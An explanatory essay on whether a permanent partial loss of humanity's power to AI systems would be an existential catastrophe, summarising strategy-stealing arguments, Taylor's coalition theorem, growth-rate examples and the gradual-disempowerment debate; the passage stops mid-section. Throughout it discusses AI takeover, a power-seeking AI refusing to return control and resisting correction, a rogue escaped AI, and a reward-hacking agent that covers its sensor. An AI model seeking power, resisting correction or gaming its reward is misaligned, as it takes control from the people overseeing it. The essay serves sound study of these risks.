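# Partial loss of power versus existential catastrophe

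## Power, shares of power and existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that either ends humanity early or permanently ruins its chances of a good future. The usual examples involve total loss, through extinction, a world dictatorship that never falls, or artificial intelligence (AI) systems taking control of everything. It is less obvious how to classify an event in which humanity permanently loses only some of its influence over the future.

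Suppose governments and companies let an AI system run half of everything humanity controls, including half the farmland, computers and weapons. The system turns out to have goals nobody intended. It refuses to give control back, and people never find a way to force it to. Humanity keeps the other half for good. People are alive, free within their half and possibly quite rich. Is their loss closely comparable to extinction, or is it more like a very large theft, terrible but limited to what was taken?

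The best-known argument for worrying about AI takeover doesn't settle whether a partial loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) sets out Joe Carlsmith's version, which is roughly as follows. People will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the wrong goals will be much easier to build than agents with the right ones, and some of the badly built agents will seek power over humans. This will scale up to "the full disempowerment of humanity", which will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith treats the last two steps separately, so a reader can agree that humans will lose control and still deny that this is a catastrophe. But both steps concern full disempowerment, so someone could accept every premise and have no opinion about a world where humans kept half the power.

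### Power as a share

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an undated essay on competition between humans and AI systems, describes power as roughly "flexible influence over the future", meaning that the holder can decide later what to use it for. Money, computers and energy are highly flexible in this sense, while even an expensive cathedral has very little flexibility. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) borrows a similar definition from Carlsmith, in which power is whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal.

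Influence over the long-run future depends on what everyone else can do, so it is measured as a share. Suppose humanity has 100 units of resources and no rivals. A century later it has 1,000 units, and AI systems that nobody controls have 9,000. Humanity is ten times richer, but if power is proportional to resources, its share of power has fallen from 100% to 10%, and the AI systems have nine times as much power as humanity in any conflict over how to use the same matter and energy.

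A party's share of power can fall even if it loses no power. Bales separates power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power-to, the ability to do a broad range of things. Illegitimate power over someone always involves a loss for that person, but power-to needn't involve a loss for anyone. When a researcher develops a cure for cancer, the researcher gets rich, the patients get healthy, and all of them can do more than before. Similarly, AI systems could become far more capable without taking anything from humans. But because shares must add up to 100%, any rise in the AI systems' share would lower someone else's, and that fall doesn't indicate whether AI systems will harm anyone. Shares are most useful as a measure when the parties compete for something fixed, and least useful when they produce things that both can use.

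A permanent fall in humanity's share of long-run power is a partial loss if humanity keeps a substantial share, and a total loss if its share falls to about zero. Humans can suffer a total loss without dying. Bales describes a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People on Earth could still find food, friends and meaningful work, so they avoid what Bales calls incapacitation. But they have no say in the broad direction of civilisation, which he calls disenfranchisement. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether "disempowerment" is the right word for their situation. Measured by share of long-run power, keeping one planet in a galaxy is a total loss, even if nobody's daily life gets worse.

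### Power, resources and value

Losing "half" may mean losing half the power, half the resources or half the value of the future, and losing half of one does not always mean losing half of the others.

Resources such as land, money, computers and energy are the main source of power, but the same resources give different holders different amounts of it. If humans legally owned half the world's computers but depended on AI systems to run them and couldn't check those systems, their real influence would be well below half. In one version of Bales's galaxy case, by contrast, humans have comparatively tiny resources but a firmer hold on Earth than those resources would suggest, because their weapons are destructive enough that seizing the planet isn't worth the risk of retaliation.

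Value is how good the future turns out to be. Measuring a fraction of it requires a zero point. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) provides a convenient one by defining the value of humanity's future as what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Losing half the value then means ending up halfway towards an outcome as bad as that extinction.

A share of power need not bring an equal share of value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a single dictator over a world regime that never falls. The society could end up anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wants. If the dictator is human, humans hold 100% of the power throughout. Greaves points out that an AI takeover combined with human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI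 goes on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. Humanity would then have no power, but the value may be high. Both cases are far-fetched, but they show that half the value can't be inferred from half the power without some account of what each side does with its half.

### The standard definitions

Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), defines an existential risk as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or that its potential to develop well will suffer "permanent and drastic destruction". Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. Neither definition quantifies the loss required, and how much loss is "drastic" is disputed.

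Both philosophers use "humanity" broadly. Bostrom uses it to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include descendants who had changed too much to count as *Homo sapiens*. An AI system built on Earth is arguably Earth-originating intelligent life too, so by Bostrom's wording an AI takeover is a catastrophe if the AI system makes poor use of the future, but not merely because our species lost. People who contrast "humanity's share" with an AI system's share usually assume that the AI system would use the future poorly.

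The definitions cover outcomes that people survive, and Bostrom's explanation starts from a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw a far larger one between the two wars. His reason was that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the survivors of the lesser war could still have nearly all of its history ahead of them. Bostrom estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people, there is room for at least $10^{16}$ more lives of normal length, even if no one leaves the planet.

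If nearly everything at stake lies in the future, losing that future can be a catastrophe even if many people survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a superintelligent AI that takes over, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* the way we have conserved giant pandas. Bostrom classes such outcomes as "flawed realization", in which civilisation reaches its full technological capability but in a form that is dismal and can't be repaired. Ord's nearest equivalent is the "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form.

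Parfit's comparison has the uncomfortable implication that losing half to the AI system could damage the long-run future more than the 99% war would. The war is incomparably worse in deaths, but it leaves most of the future intact because the survivors can rebuild. The AI system in the example kills nobody, but humanity never gets its half back.

### Chance, bad goals and permanence

Nobody knows how the future will go, so these comparisons usually rely on expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the full value of the future is 1 and extinction is 0, a coin toss between the two has an expected value of 0.5, and so does a guaranteed future with half the full value. Someone who goes by expected value alone should therefore be indifferent between losing half the value for certain and running a 50% risk of extinction, which means a bounded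 loss can still be large.

The half-loss example also relied on an unaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In a modest case that Thorstad mentions, an agent rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, and Thorstad uses that example to argue that misalignment alone is not enough for a takeover. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to control the world. An AI system that wanted a fair amount of power, and no more, could cause a partial loss.

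The loss matters over the long run only if it lasts. Lock-in happens when civilisation enters a state, such as a division of power, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better ...?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of star systems. If they are much easier to defend than to capture, whoever gets them first could in principle hold them indefinitely. Owners might trade some or give some away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

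Lock-in doesn't require that escape be impossible. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of ever being overthrown, and thinks that so small a chance doesn't stop its arrival from counting as an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* raises a different problem, which is that the term "lock-in" suggests a state nobody can get out of, while a society may also stay on one path because powerful agents keep steering it that way, though they could do otherwise. In the half-loss example, it would make little difference to the humans whether the AI system couldn't return its half or never chose to.

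AI dominates this discussion partly because it might make such permanence achievable. Human regimes have always had to worry about their supporters' loyalty. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), permanent loyalty would be far easier to get from AI supporters. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) makes a stronger claim, that artificial general intelligence could let institutions competently pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

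### Delegated power and lost power

People often delegate power without losing it. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares this to investing. If you put money into a sound fund, you can get it back when you ask, but if you put it into a Ponzi scheme, you can't, and you are permanently poorer. Humanity could likewise let AI systems run half the economy and still have 100% of the power, provided people could take back or redirect the work whenever they wanted. The amount of work machines do is therefore a poor measure of how much power humans have lost.

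Unlike a faulty machine, an unaligned system may resist correction. Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that a system that isn't trying to gain or keep power can do a lot of damage, but only as much as its existing power allows, whereas a system that does seek power works against the people trying to contain it.

It can be hard to say when delegation turned into loss, just as a Ponzi scheme may look like a sound fund until somebody asks for their money. Greaves describes a case with the same structure. A dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement forms, but only the regime's inner circle knows that its technology has made its rule permanent. Greaves is inclined to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that the later discovery is only evidence of it. By the same reasoning, humanity lost its half when it lost the ability to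 take control back, and the refusal only revealed that loss.

A voluntary transfer of power can still be permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that advanced AI will let people and countries make commitments they can never revoke. A government that bound itself for ever to an AI system's decisions would have given up flexible influence, even if it was happy with every decision the system later made. Whether it had also given up value would depend on those decisions.

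### Four views of a partial loss

On the proportional view, losing a given fraction of power means losing about the same fraction of the future's value, so losing half would be enormously bad but not an existential catastrophe. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* takes this view but also raises the concern that partial losses tend to grow, because whoever takes half may use it to get the rest. These claims are compatible because the proportional view is about how much a stable half is worth, not whether it would stay at half.

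The proportional view conflicts with the idea that futures are nearly all-or-nothing. If almost every possible future is either close to worthless or close to a single very high value, very few are half that good, and a humanity with half the power will end up near one extreme or the other. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this idea Dichotomy and rejects it in favour of the view that the value of futures varies by degree. On that view, a partial loss of power can do lasting damage of almost any size, and the damage need not be proportional to the power lost.

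## The argument that losing half the power loses half the value

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* makes the most direct argument for the proportional view. The essay is unsigned and undated, but it appears on the personal blog of Mark Xu, who does alignment research at the Alignment Research Center. Xu starts from the fear that AI systems will one day hold roughly all the power and asks what would have to happen first.

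Humanity starts with 100% of the power. To end up with none, it must first irreversibly give some away. Xu infers that this would take a mistake, since humanity doesn't want to lose power. The mistake might be to delegate high-level decisions to an AI system that turns out to be unaligned.

So far humanity has lost only what it handed over, just as someone who puts half their savings into a Ponzi scheme still has the other half. Xu reasons that with half the flexible influence over the long-term future, humanity can achieve half the future's potential value. He accepts that this is only half as good as having all the power, but says it is not an existential catastrophe.

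Xu also thinks humanity is unlikely to give away all its power by accident. If that's right, a total loss requires a second step, in which an AI system that starts with some of the power uses it to get the rest. The initial mistake and the AI's later growth in power are separate problems, and on this argument only the later growth can turn a partial loss into an existential catastrophe.

Xu's example of a loss that doesn't grow is a paperclip maximiser, the standard thought-experiment AI that wants only more paperclips. If humanity accidentally gives it 10% of the power and it starts making paperclips, a tenth of the future is lost, but the loss stops there because making paperclips doesn't bring the AI any more power. The example is a little artificial, because an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would probably do better to use its 10% to gain more power first and make the paperclips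 later.

### What a difference in growth rates does

To show how growth could turn a partial loss into a total one, Xu imagines that you have $100 and accidentally give $50 of it to a competing investment firm. The firm triples its money every year, while you only double yours. After $t$ years, your share of the combined wealth is

$$\frac{50 \cdot 2^t}{50 \cdot 2^t + 50 \cdot 3^t} = \frac{1}{1 + 1.5^t}.$$

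| Year | Your money | The firm's money | Your share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $50 | 50% |
| 1 | $100 | $150 | 40% |
| 5 | $1,600 | $12,150 | 11.6% |
| 10 | $51,200 | $2,952,450 | 1.7% |
| 20 | about $52 million | about $174 billion | 0.03% |

After ten years your money has grown 1,024-fold, but your share has fallen from half to about 1.7%. If influence over the future depends on shares, you have lost nearly all of your influence even though your money grew every year.

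A smaller gap in growth rates has the same effect more slowly. If one side grew at 3% a year and the other at 2%, the slower side's share would take about 416 years to fall from half to 1.7%. That's a very long time for an investor, but very short compared with the billion years over which Bostrom counted future lives. A larger starting share only delays the decline. If humanity started with 90 units against the AI's 10, and the AI tripled its units each year while humanity doubled its own, it would overtake humanity in about five and a half years.

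The slower side can keep a substantial share if the growth rates become equal early enough. If the two sides in Xu's example grow at different rates for three years and at the same rate after that, the slower side's share falls to about 23% and stays there. So a partial loss becomes total only if the faster side keeps growing faster.

The starting share can also be larger than it looks. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, a post based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, Xu imagines an employee who goes rogue from a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, or 0.01% of its money. Even if the employee's money doubled relative to the fund's every year, catching up would take about 13 years. But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, which account for much of its value, and so may have left with closer to 10% of that value. Xu thinks an escaped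 AI system would be in a similar position. The system is itself the valuable software that its developer spent heavily to train, so its initial share of power could be far larger than the money and computers it controls would suggest.

### Taylor's theorem about coalitions

Xu answers the growth worry by arguing that humanity could grow by the same methods as the AI. If humanity has lost 10% of its power to the AI, it can divide the remaining 90% into nine chunks, each as powerful as the AI, and have each one copy the AI. The AI has no advantage over any single chunk, so each chunk should do as well as the AI on average, and humanity should keep its 90%.

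Jessica Taylor proves a formal version of this in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player $i$ of $n$ chooses an action $A_i$, and the rules then divide a single prize among the players. The division can also depend on some unknown fact about the world, $X$. Player $i$ receives a share $s_i(X, A_1, \dots, A_n)$. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1. The game is symmetric if the rules treat all players alike, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players with a joint policy, which is a possibly random rule for choosing their actions.

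Taylor's theorem applies to any whole number $k$ greater than 1. If a coalition contains at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players in a symmetric unit-sum game and can choose its policy knowing the other coalitions' policies, it can secure an expected share of at least $(k-1)/k$, whatever $X$ is.

In a 90/10 split of 100 players, humanity controls 90 and an unaligned AI controls 10. Humanity divides its players into nine groups of ten, and each group independently chooses its actions using the AI's policy. All ten groups are then the same size and behave the same way, so by symmetry each has the same expected share, $e$. The ten shares add up to 1, so $e$ is a tenth and humanity's expected share is nine tenths. A 99/1 split works the same way, with 99 human groups and one AI group. If the numbers don't divide evenly, the leftover human players can do anything. With $k-1$ human groups and one AI group,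 the groups' expected shares add up to $ke$, which can't exceed 1, so the AI's expected share is at most $1/k$.

The nine human groups don't have to coordinate with one another, and each needs only as much internal coordination as the AI's own players have. Taylor thinks this matters because a small coalition could probably spy on a large one more easily than the large one could spy on it, so a plan that relied on the large coalition keeping a secret would be implausible.

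Humanity doesn't need to predict the future well either. In an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, Taylor imagines that the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years and nobody knows which. Some people buy solar panels that absorb green light, and others buy panels that absorb blue. If 60% of the panels bought are green-absorbing, a buyer with no opinion can spend 60% of the budget on those and 40% on blue-absorbing ones. That buyer will then produce the same percentage of the world's energy under either sun, though someone who knew the color in advance could do better.

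The theorem's guarantee rises in steps, which the 90/10 example does not show. A coalition with half of the players can secure half of the prize, and one with two thirds can secure two thirds, but a coalition with 60% is sure of only half. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no better general guarantee is possible, and a game with five players shows why. Each player picks red or blue, and those who picked the rarer colour split the prize. If two allied players pick different colours, the other three can at best get one member into the rarer colour, where that member splits the prize with one of the pair, so 60% of the players get only half of the prize.

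The theorem guarantees nothing to a group with less than half the power, so exactly half is the smallest share that gives humanity any guarantee. Taylor proves this with a game in which every player names a number and the prize goes to those who named the most popular one. A coalition of 51 players out of 100 can pick a number at random and all name it. The other 49 can only guess, so with a thousand numbers to choose from, they can expect at most 0.1% of the prize between them. Real struggles for power may look nothing like this game, but it shows that symmetric rules and a fixed total aren't enough to protect a large minority.

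The guarantee also concerns *expected* shares. A lottery that gives the whole prize to one random player is a symmetric unit-sum game. A coalition with half of the players has an expected share of 50%, but it gets either everything or nothing. If humanity were that coalition, it would face an even chance of losing all its power. The theorem does limit the chance of total loss, because a coalition with an expected share of 90% can't have more than a 10% chance of ending up with nothing. If value is proportional to share, the lottery has the same expected value as a certain half, but the difference between them matters for whether a partial loss will stay partial.

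Finally, the coalition has to know the other side's policy and be able to copy it. Taylor regards this as a major problem in practice. The best way to gain resources depends on where you are and what you already have, so copying someone else's actions exactly may be useless. Humanity would have to copy how the AI turns its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor says it isn't obvious how to do this.

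### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applies the same reasoning to the real world. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. If this is true and unaligned AI systems control 1% of the world's resources, the humans who control the other 99% should end up with about 99% of the long-run influence.

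*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) traces the name "strategy-stealing" to a proof about two-player board games in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the player who moves second had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy, so both players would be sure to win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no such strategy. The proof and Christiano's assumption share the idea that a good strategy is available to both sides.

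Humans might be unable to understand an AI system's strategy, let alone carry it out, so Christiano imagines them having their own AI systems, which are aligned with them and know everything the unaligned systems know about which resources will be useful. A person could ask for something as general as influence to use later, and the system would work out how to get it. The assumption therefore presupposes a lot of success at alignment, because without it nobody on the human side could carry out the unaligned AI's strategy.

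The main reason to believe the assumption is that very different goals call for many of the same early steps. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with art and someone who wants to fill it with paperclips both need energy, computers, money and protection from attack. Researchers call such shared aims convergent instrumental goals. Taylor's *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf* quotes Christiano's claim that AI catastrophes mostly come from AI systems failing to pursue these goals effectively on people's behalf.

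Xu argues that humans wouldn't want to copy a strategy of making paperclips, but they don't need to, because it doesn't threaten their share. Only strategies that gain power threaten it, and humans may find exactly those strategies useful too. Xu allows for exceptions. For example, an AI system might become more powerful if all the humans were dead, and humanity can't copy that.

Christiano thinks that if everyone is after the same resources, what people do now mostly changes the relative weight of different preferences in the long-run future. The future is a mixture of what various parties want, with each party's preferences weighted by its influence. Taylor similarly thinks that unless something damages the world so badly that no one can ever settle space, the share of the universe's resources that humans can reach will be close to their share of power when settlement begins. On this view,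 an AI system that gains influence changes who gets to use the universe much more than how much of it can be used.

That makes the contest look like a unit-sum game, at least to people who care mostly about the very long run. A commenter on *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* thinks the situation is mostly unit-sum for such people once alignment is almost completely solved, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. The main objection in the discussion, which draws on the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, is that rivals racing to settle space might use up much of what they are competing for. Another objection is that wars, or even threats of war, would also stop the total from being fixed.

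Most people care about more than the very long run, and Christiano's simplest way of handling this is to count only the part of their preferences that concerns the long term. Suppose humanity has 90 units of resources and an unaligned AI has 10. If people spend half of theirs on the present and the AI saves everything, humanity enters the long-term contest with 45 units to the AI's 10, a share of 82% rather than 90%. Christiano thinks this may give unaligned AI systems a one-time advantage but doesn't change the basic dynamics afterwards. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, replies in the comments that even a one-time advantage could lose us much of the universe's potential value. Christiano answers that he also worries about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future. A one-time advantage does leave the loss partial, but the loss could still be large.

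Christiano goes through eleven ways the assumption could fail, and he thinks it's not really true but is a good enough approximation to be useful. He told Dai that he meant it as something to assume in an argument, for example to show that a particular AI design would lead to an acceptable outcome if the assumption held. Dai thought it worked better as something for researchers to try to make true. The assumption is much less secure than Taylor's theorem, which is proved but applies only to games that meet its conditions. A commenter on *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* complains that people often cite the assumption as though it were a theorem.

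### What the argument needs

Xu's conclusion about a humanity that has lost half its power depends on four premises.

1. Value is proportional to share. Xu goes from half of the influence to half of the potential value in a single sentence, without arguing for the step. Dai noticed a similar jump in how people use the strategy-stealing assumption. Sometimes they mean only that humans can capture a similar amount of influence, and sometimes they also mean that this influence would lead to a good enough outcome. The second claim is stronger, and a theorem about how players divide a prize can't show what the prize is worth to them.

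2. Shares stay roughly fixed after the initial loss. Taylor's theorem and Christiano's assumption both support this premise, and it's the only one of the four that they do support. If it fails, humanity could go the way of the slower investor, who was down to 1.7% after ten years.

3. The other holders of power do no harm with it. Let humanity's share be $s$, and count each unit of power in human hands as producing one unit of value. If a unit in the AI's hands produces $v$, the total is $s + (1-s)v$. The proportional view sets $v$ to zero, which suits paperclips, but a negative $v$ would make losing half the power cost more than half the value.

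4. Losing half falls below the threshold for an existential catastrophe. Xu states this rather than arguing for it. Bostrom's definition requires a "drastic" loss of potential, and a reader could accept the first three premises and still think that losing half of everything is drastic.

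## Why a partial loss might grow into a total one

Humanity will keep its remaining share of power only if it can gain power about as fast as the AI systems it competes with, and there are many reasons to doubt that it can. People need food and clean air, they change their minds, and they want to spend some of their money now instead of investing it all. If such things slow humans down for long enough, their share will shrink towards zero, even if they never make another mistake like the one that caused the first loss.

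### Copying a strategy you can't follow

Xu concedes that copying the AI could fail in two ways. Humans might be unable to work out the AI's strategy, just as a hedge fund may not know how a secretive competitor makes its money. Or they might know the strategy but be unable to carry it out. For example, a human Go player can know that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, searches through an enormous number of possible continuations before it moves, but still be unable to do the same.

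A better understanding of the strategy can make up for a lack of skill. A fund that learns only that its rival trained a large model on historical prices will need good engineers to do the same. If it had the rival's code and data, it could run them without good engineers. A very competent fund might need only the instruction "do the best thing to make money". Xu therefore sees strategy-stealing as one purpose of interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI systems.

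Copying also takes time, but a delay that doesn't grow does limited damage. Suppose humanity has 90 units of power and the AI has 10, and the AI triples its units every year. If humanity gains no power for one year and matches the AI's growth rate from then on, humanity's share drops from 90% to 75% and stays there. If the delay grows with every new idea the AI has, humanity's share keeps dropping.

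### Disadvantages that come with being human

Any group might struggle to copy a cleverer rival, but several of the eleven failure modes that Christiano lists are more specific to humans. He thinks the most important is that alignment may be hard. If people can build very capable AI systems but can only make them want paperclips, then building one greatly helps people who want paperclips and nobody else. A less extreme problem is that some goals are easier to train for than others. Anyone can check whether an AI system made money this quarter, but it may take decades to find out whether it left its owner in a good position. Xu similarly worries that AI systems may be better at convincing people that they did what was wanted than at doing it.

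Institutions can have the same problem. If organisations that chase easily measured targets outcompete the others, those targets will gain influence whether or not anyone cares about them. Christiano takes this seriously but worries more about AI alignment, because institutions have so far been much worse than people at gathering power for themselves. Most of what a company earns goes to its employees and shareholders, which is reassuring only as long as they are human.

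Human values also drift from one generation to the next, while an AI system might be able to keep its goals fixed. A sixteenth-century noble with detailed wishes for our century had few ways to bring them about. Christiano regards this as the main way strategy-stealing has failed historically, but he doesn't worry about it much because he is fairly happy for later generations to get what they want. Drift also doesn't reduce humanity's share of power, because the descendants are human too.

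A more obvious disadvantage for an AI system working for people is that it has to keep them alive, partly so that they can say what they want. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips doesn't have to do this, though it does have fragile infrastructure of its own to protect. Christiano thinks that in an extreme case people could go into some kind of storage and come out later, but that this almost certainly won't be necessary.

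Human minds may be harder to protect. If an AI system does whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect it by changing what the owner wants. People could defend themselves by talking to others only under very controlled conditions, but most would hate to live like that. Christiano thinks this could make persuasion a worse problem than physical danger. Persuasion can also favour some goals over others even when nobody tricks anyone. If people decide the future partly by arguing about it, goals that are easy to argue for have an advantage over goals that are equally good but hard to explain.

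Coordination may also be easier for AI systems, especially around simple goals. Taylor's proof requires each human group to be internally coordinated, which is a demanding condition if the AI consists of a million copies of one system with the same goal. A human group with the same resources may include people who disagree about religion or taxes, or who don't want to belong to the group.

The last of these disadvantages is that people care about the present. Suppose AI systems have 1% of the world's resources and invest everything in long-run influence, while humans have 99% and invest a tenth of it. The contest is then between 1 unit and 9.9 units, so the AI's share is

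$$\frac{1}{1 + 9.9} \approx 9.2\%.$$

The AI systems have multiplied their share by nine, but humans still have about 91%. This is Christiano's one-time advantage, provided that humans let their 9.9 units grow at the same rate as the AI's. But humans might keep spending. If both sides earn 10% a year, and the AI reinvests all of it while humans reinvest only a tenth, the AI's resources grow by 10% a year and humanity's by 1%. The AI then draws level after about 54 years, despite having started with 1%. Humanity can therefore lose either a small part of its share or nearly all of it, depending on whether people spend nine tenths once or every year.

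In the comments, Christiano adds a problem that he says probably belonged in his post. People who don't think much about the long-term future may give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. The AI's share would rise a little if they dropped out of the competition, but it would rise more if they gave the AI their resources.

### AI that defers to people's mistakes

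Wei Dai's main objection, in the discussion under Christiano's post, applies even if humans have AI systems that serve them faithfully. Christiano wants such systems to be corrigible, meaning roughly that they let people correct them and stay in control. Dai points out that people make many kinds of mistakes about how to get what they want. An AI that defers to those mistakes will do worse than one that understands its user's real goals and pursues them as well as it can. It will also do worse than an unaligned AI, which no human holds back and which may exploit the mistakes.

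One of the mistakes Dai has in mind is failing to understand a complex or subtle strategy. This is the same as Xu's first failure, but it arises even though the human side has an AI clever enough to think of the strategy, because a person still has to approve what the AI proposes.

Christiano replies that the user's instruction would be closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to "start a car company", and the AI would work out the details. Dai answers that Christiano's earlier writings describe AI systems with much narrower tasks, such as scheduling an appointment without annoying anyone. Dai thinks Christiano relies on the narrow version to argue that the AI is safe and on the broad version to argue that it can compete. Christiano says the narrow systems are only components used in training, and that the AI people would deploy follows what its user would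 prefer on reflection.

Another commenter, Issa Rice, raises a problem that follows from this. The point of reflection is that people change their minds, so an AI that follows your reflective preferences will sometimes do things you currently dislike. Christiano doesn't expect this to happen with corrigibility itself, because a well-calibrated AI with a good understanding of people would usually be right about how much control they want. The participants never settle the matter, and at one point Christiano says he mostly intends to give up on communicating about it for now.

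Dai seems to be right that there is a trade-off, but its size is an empirical question. An AI system that asks permission once a year falls only slightly behind a rival that never asks, while one that asks before every trade falls far behind. The worst case for humanity is a contest that keeps speeding up, because people don't get any faster at answering requests.

### Losing power without a fight

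The AI systems discussed so far have been rivals trying to get ahead, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose nearly all their influence even if no AI system tried to take it. They think that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote, shop and complain, but largely because all three need human labour and participation. It's hard to appreciate how much this dependence matters, because every society so far has needed people.

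People have money to spend mainly because they do useful work. US consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and by the paper's figures labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms make coffee because people want it and can pay for it. If AI systems do the work instead, people lose their wages, and firms gradually shift to serving whoever else has money.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator has to avoid antagonising the police, who might refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. The paper's closest existing example of a state that needs its people less is the rentier state, which is funded by something like oil revenue. Such states tend to be less responsive to their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and had automated its police would need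 its citizens even less.

The argument about culture is the least familiar of the three. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful an ideology could get and still survive, though it never prevented harmful ones. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another, an ideology could spread even if it was disastrous for every human who believed it.

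Competition then drives the loss of human control that a power-seeking AI causes in other scenarios. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defence worries about a neighbour that no longer does. Every AI system involved might be doing exactly what its operator asked. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one part of society could rescue another. If people lose their wages and the state supports them instead, they come to depend on the state just as it stops needing them.

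The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Its example of relative disempowerment is the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern technology has helped them produce more elaborate art and build stronger ties with one another, yet they are marginal within the countries around them. Relative disempowerment alone amounts to a total loss if it goes far enough.

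### Would nobody stop it?

Many people would presumably notice this happening. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that in Kulveit's story society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The story has plenty of feedback that makes things worse and none that makes them better, although people have often organised against technologies they disliked. He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before the AI arrives. Such conflict would make a smooth decline less likely, but it wouldn't make humanity's share safe. People might win the conflict, or they might fight one another and leave the AI systems stronger.

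In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique, the researcher Tom Davidson asks how the people at the top would lose power. He considers a scenario in which technical alignment succeeds and a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies. They all have truthful AI advisers who can warn them of what is coming. They also have strong reasons to make a deal, and deals are easier to keep because they interact repeatedly. Davidson finds it much more plausible that ordinary people lose their power to this small group than that the group loses power too. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

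Davidson's preferred scenario would be awful for most people, but it isn't a partial loss of humanity's power in the sense used here, because a handful of humans would have all of that power.

Kulveit replies in the comments that the person nominally in charge of an institution is often more like its servant. British officials collect taxes in the name of the king, who once had much say over the money and now has almost none. In the same way, a government's AI systems might serve the government as an institution, while presidents and ministers only sign documents. Another commenter objects that English kings didn't lose their power through a subtle process that nobody noticed. Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. That history looks more like an ordinary AI takeover followed by concessions.

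One of the paper's authors offers a different mechanism. A leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI do as it pleases afterwards. Leaders who refused would then have to compete with those who accepted.

Davidson also tries to build the strongest version of the argument, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In his version, the AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. People deploy them anyway to get ahead of each other, and come to believe that it's fine for the AI systems to spend most of the proceeds on themselves. Each user gets a tiny amount of value, while the AI diverts more than 99% to its own purposes. A sensible minority could still use strategy-stealing to keep its share of global wealth, but by then that share is less than 1%. So even if the strategy-stealing assumption holds for everyone who tries the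 strategy, humanity could lose nearly everything because most people don't try.

### Whether owning capital would protect humans

Davidson doubts the economic part of the argument mainly because humans own nearly everything. If AI systems do all the work and receive no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital, such as machines, land and company shares.

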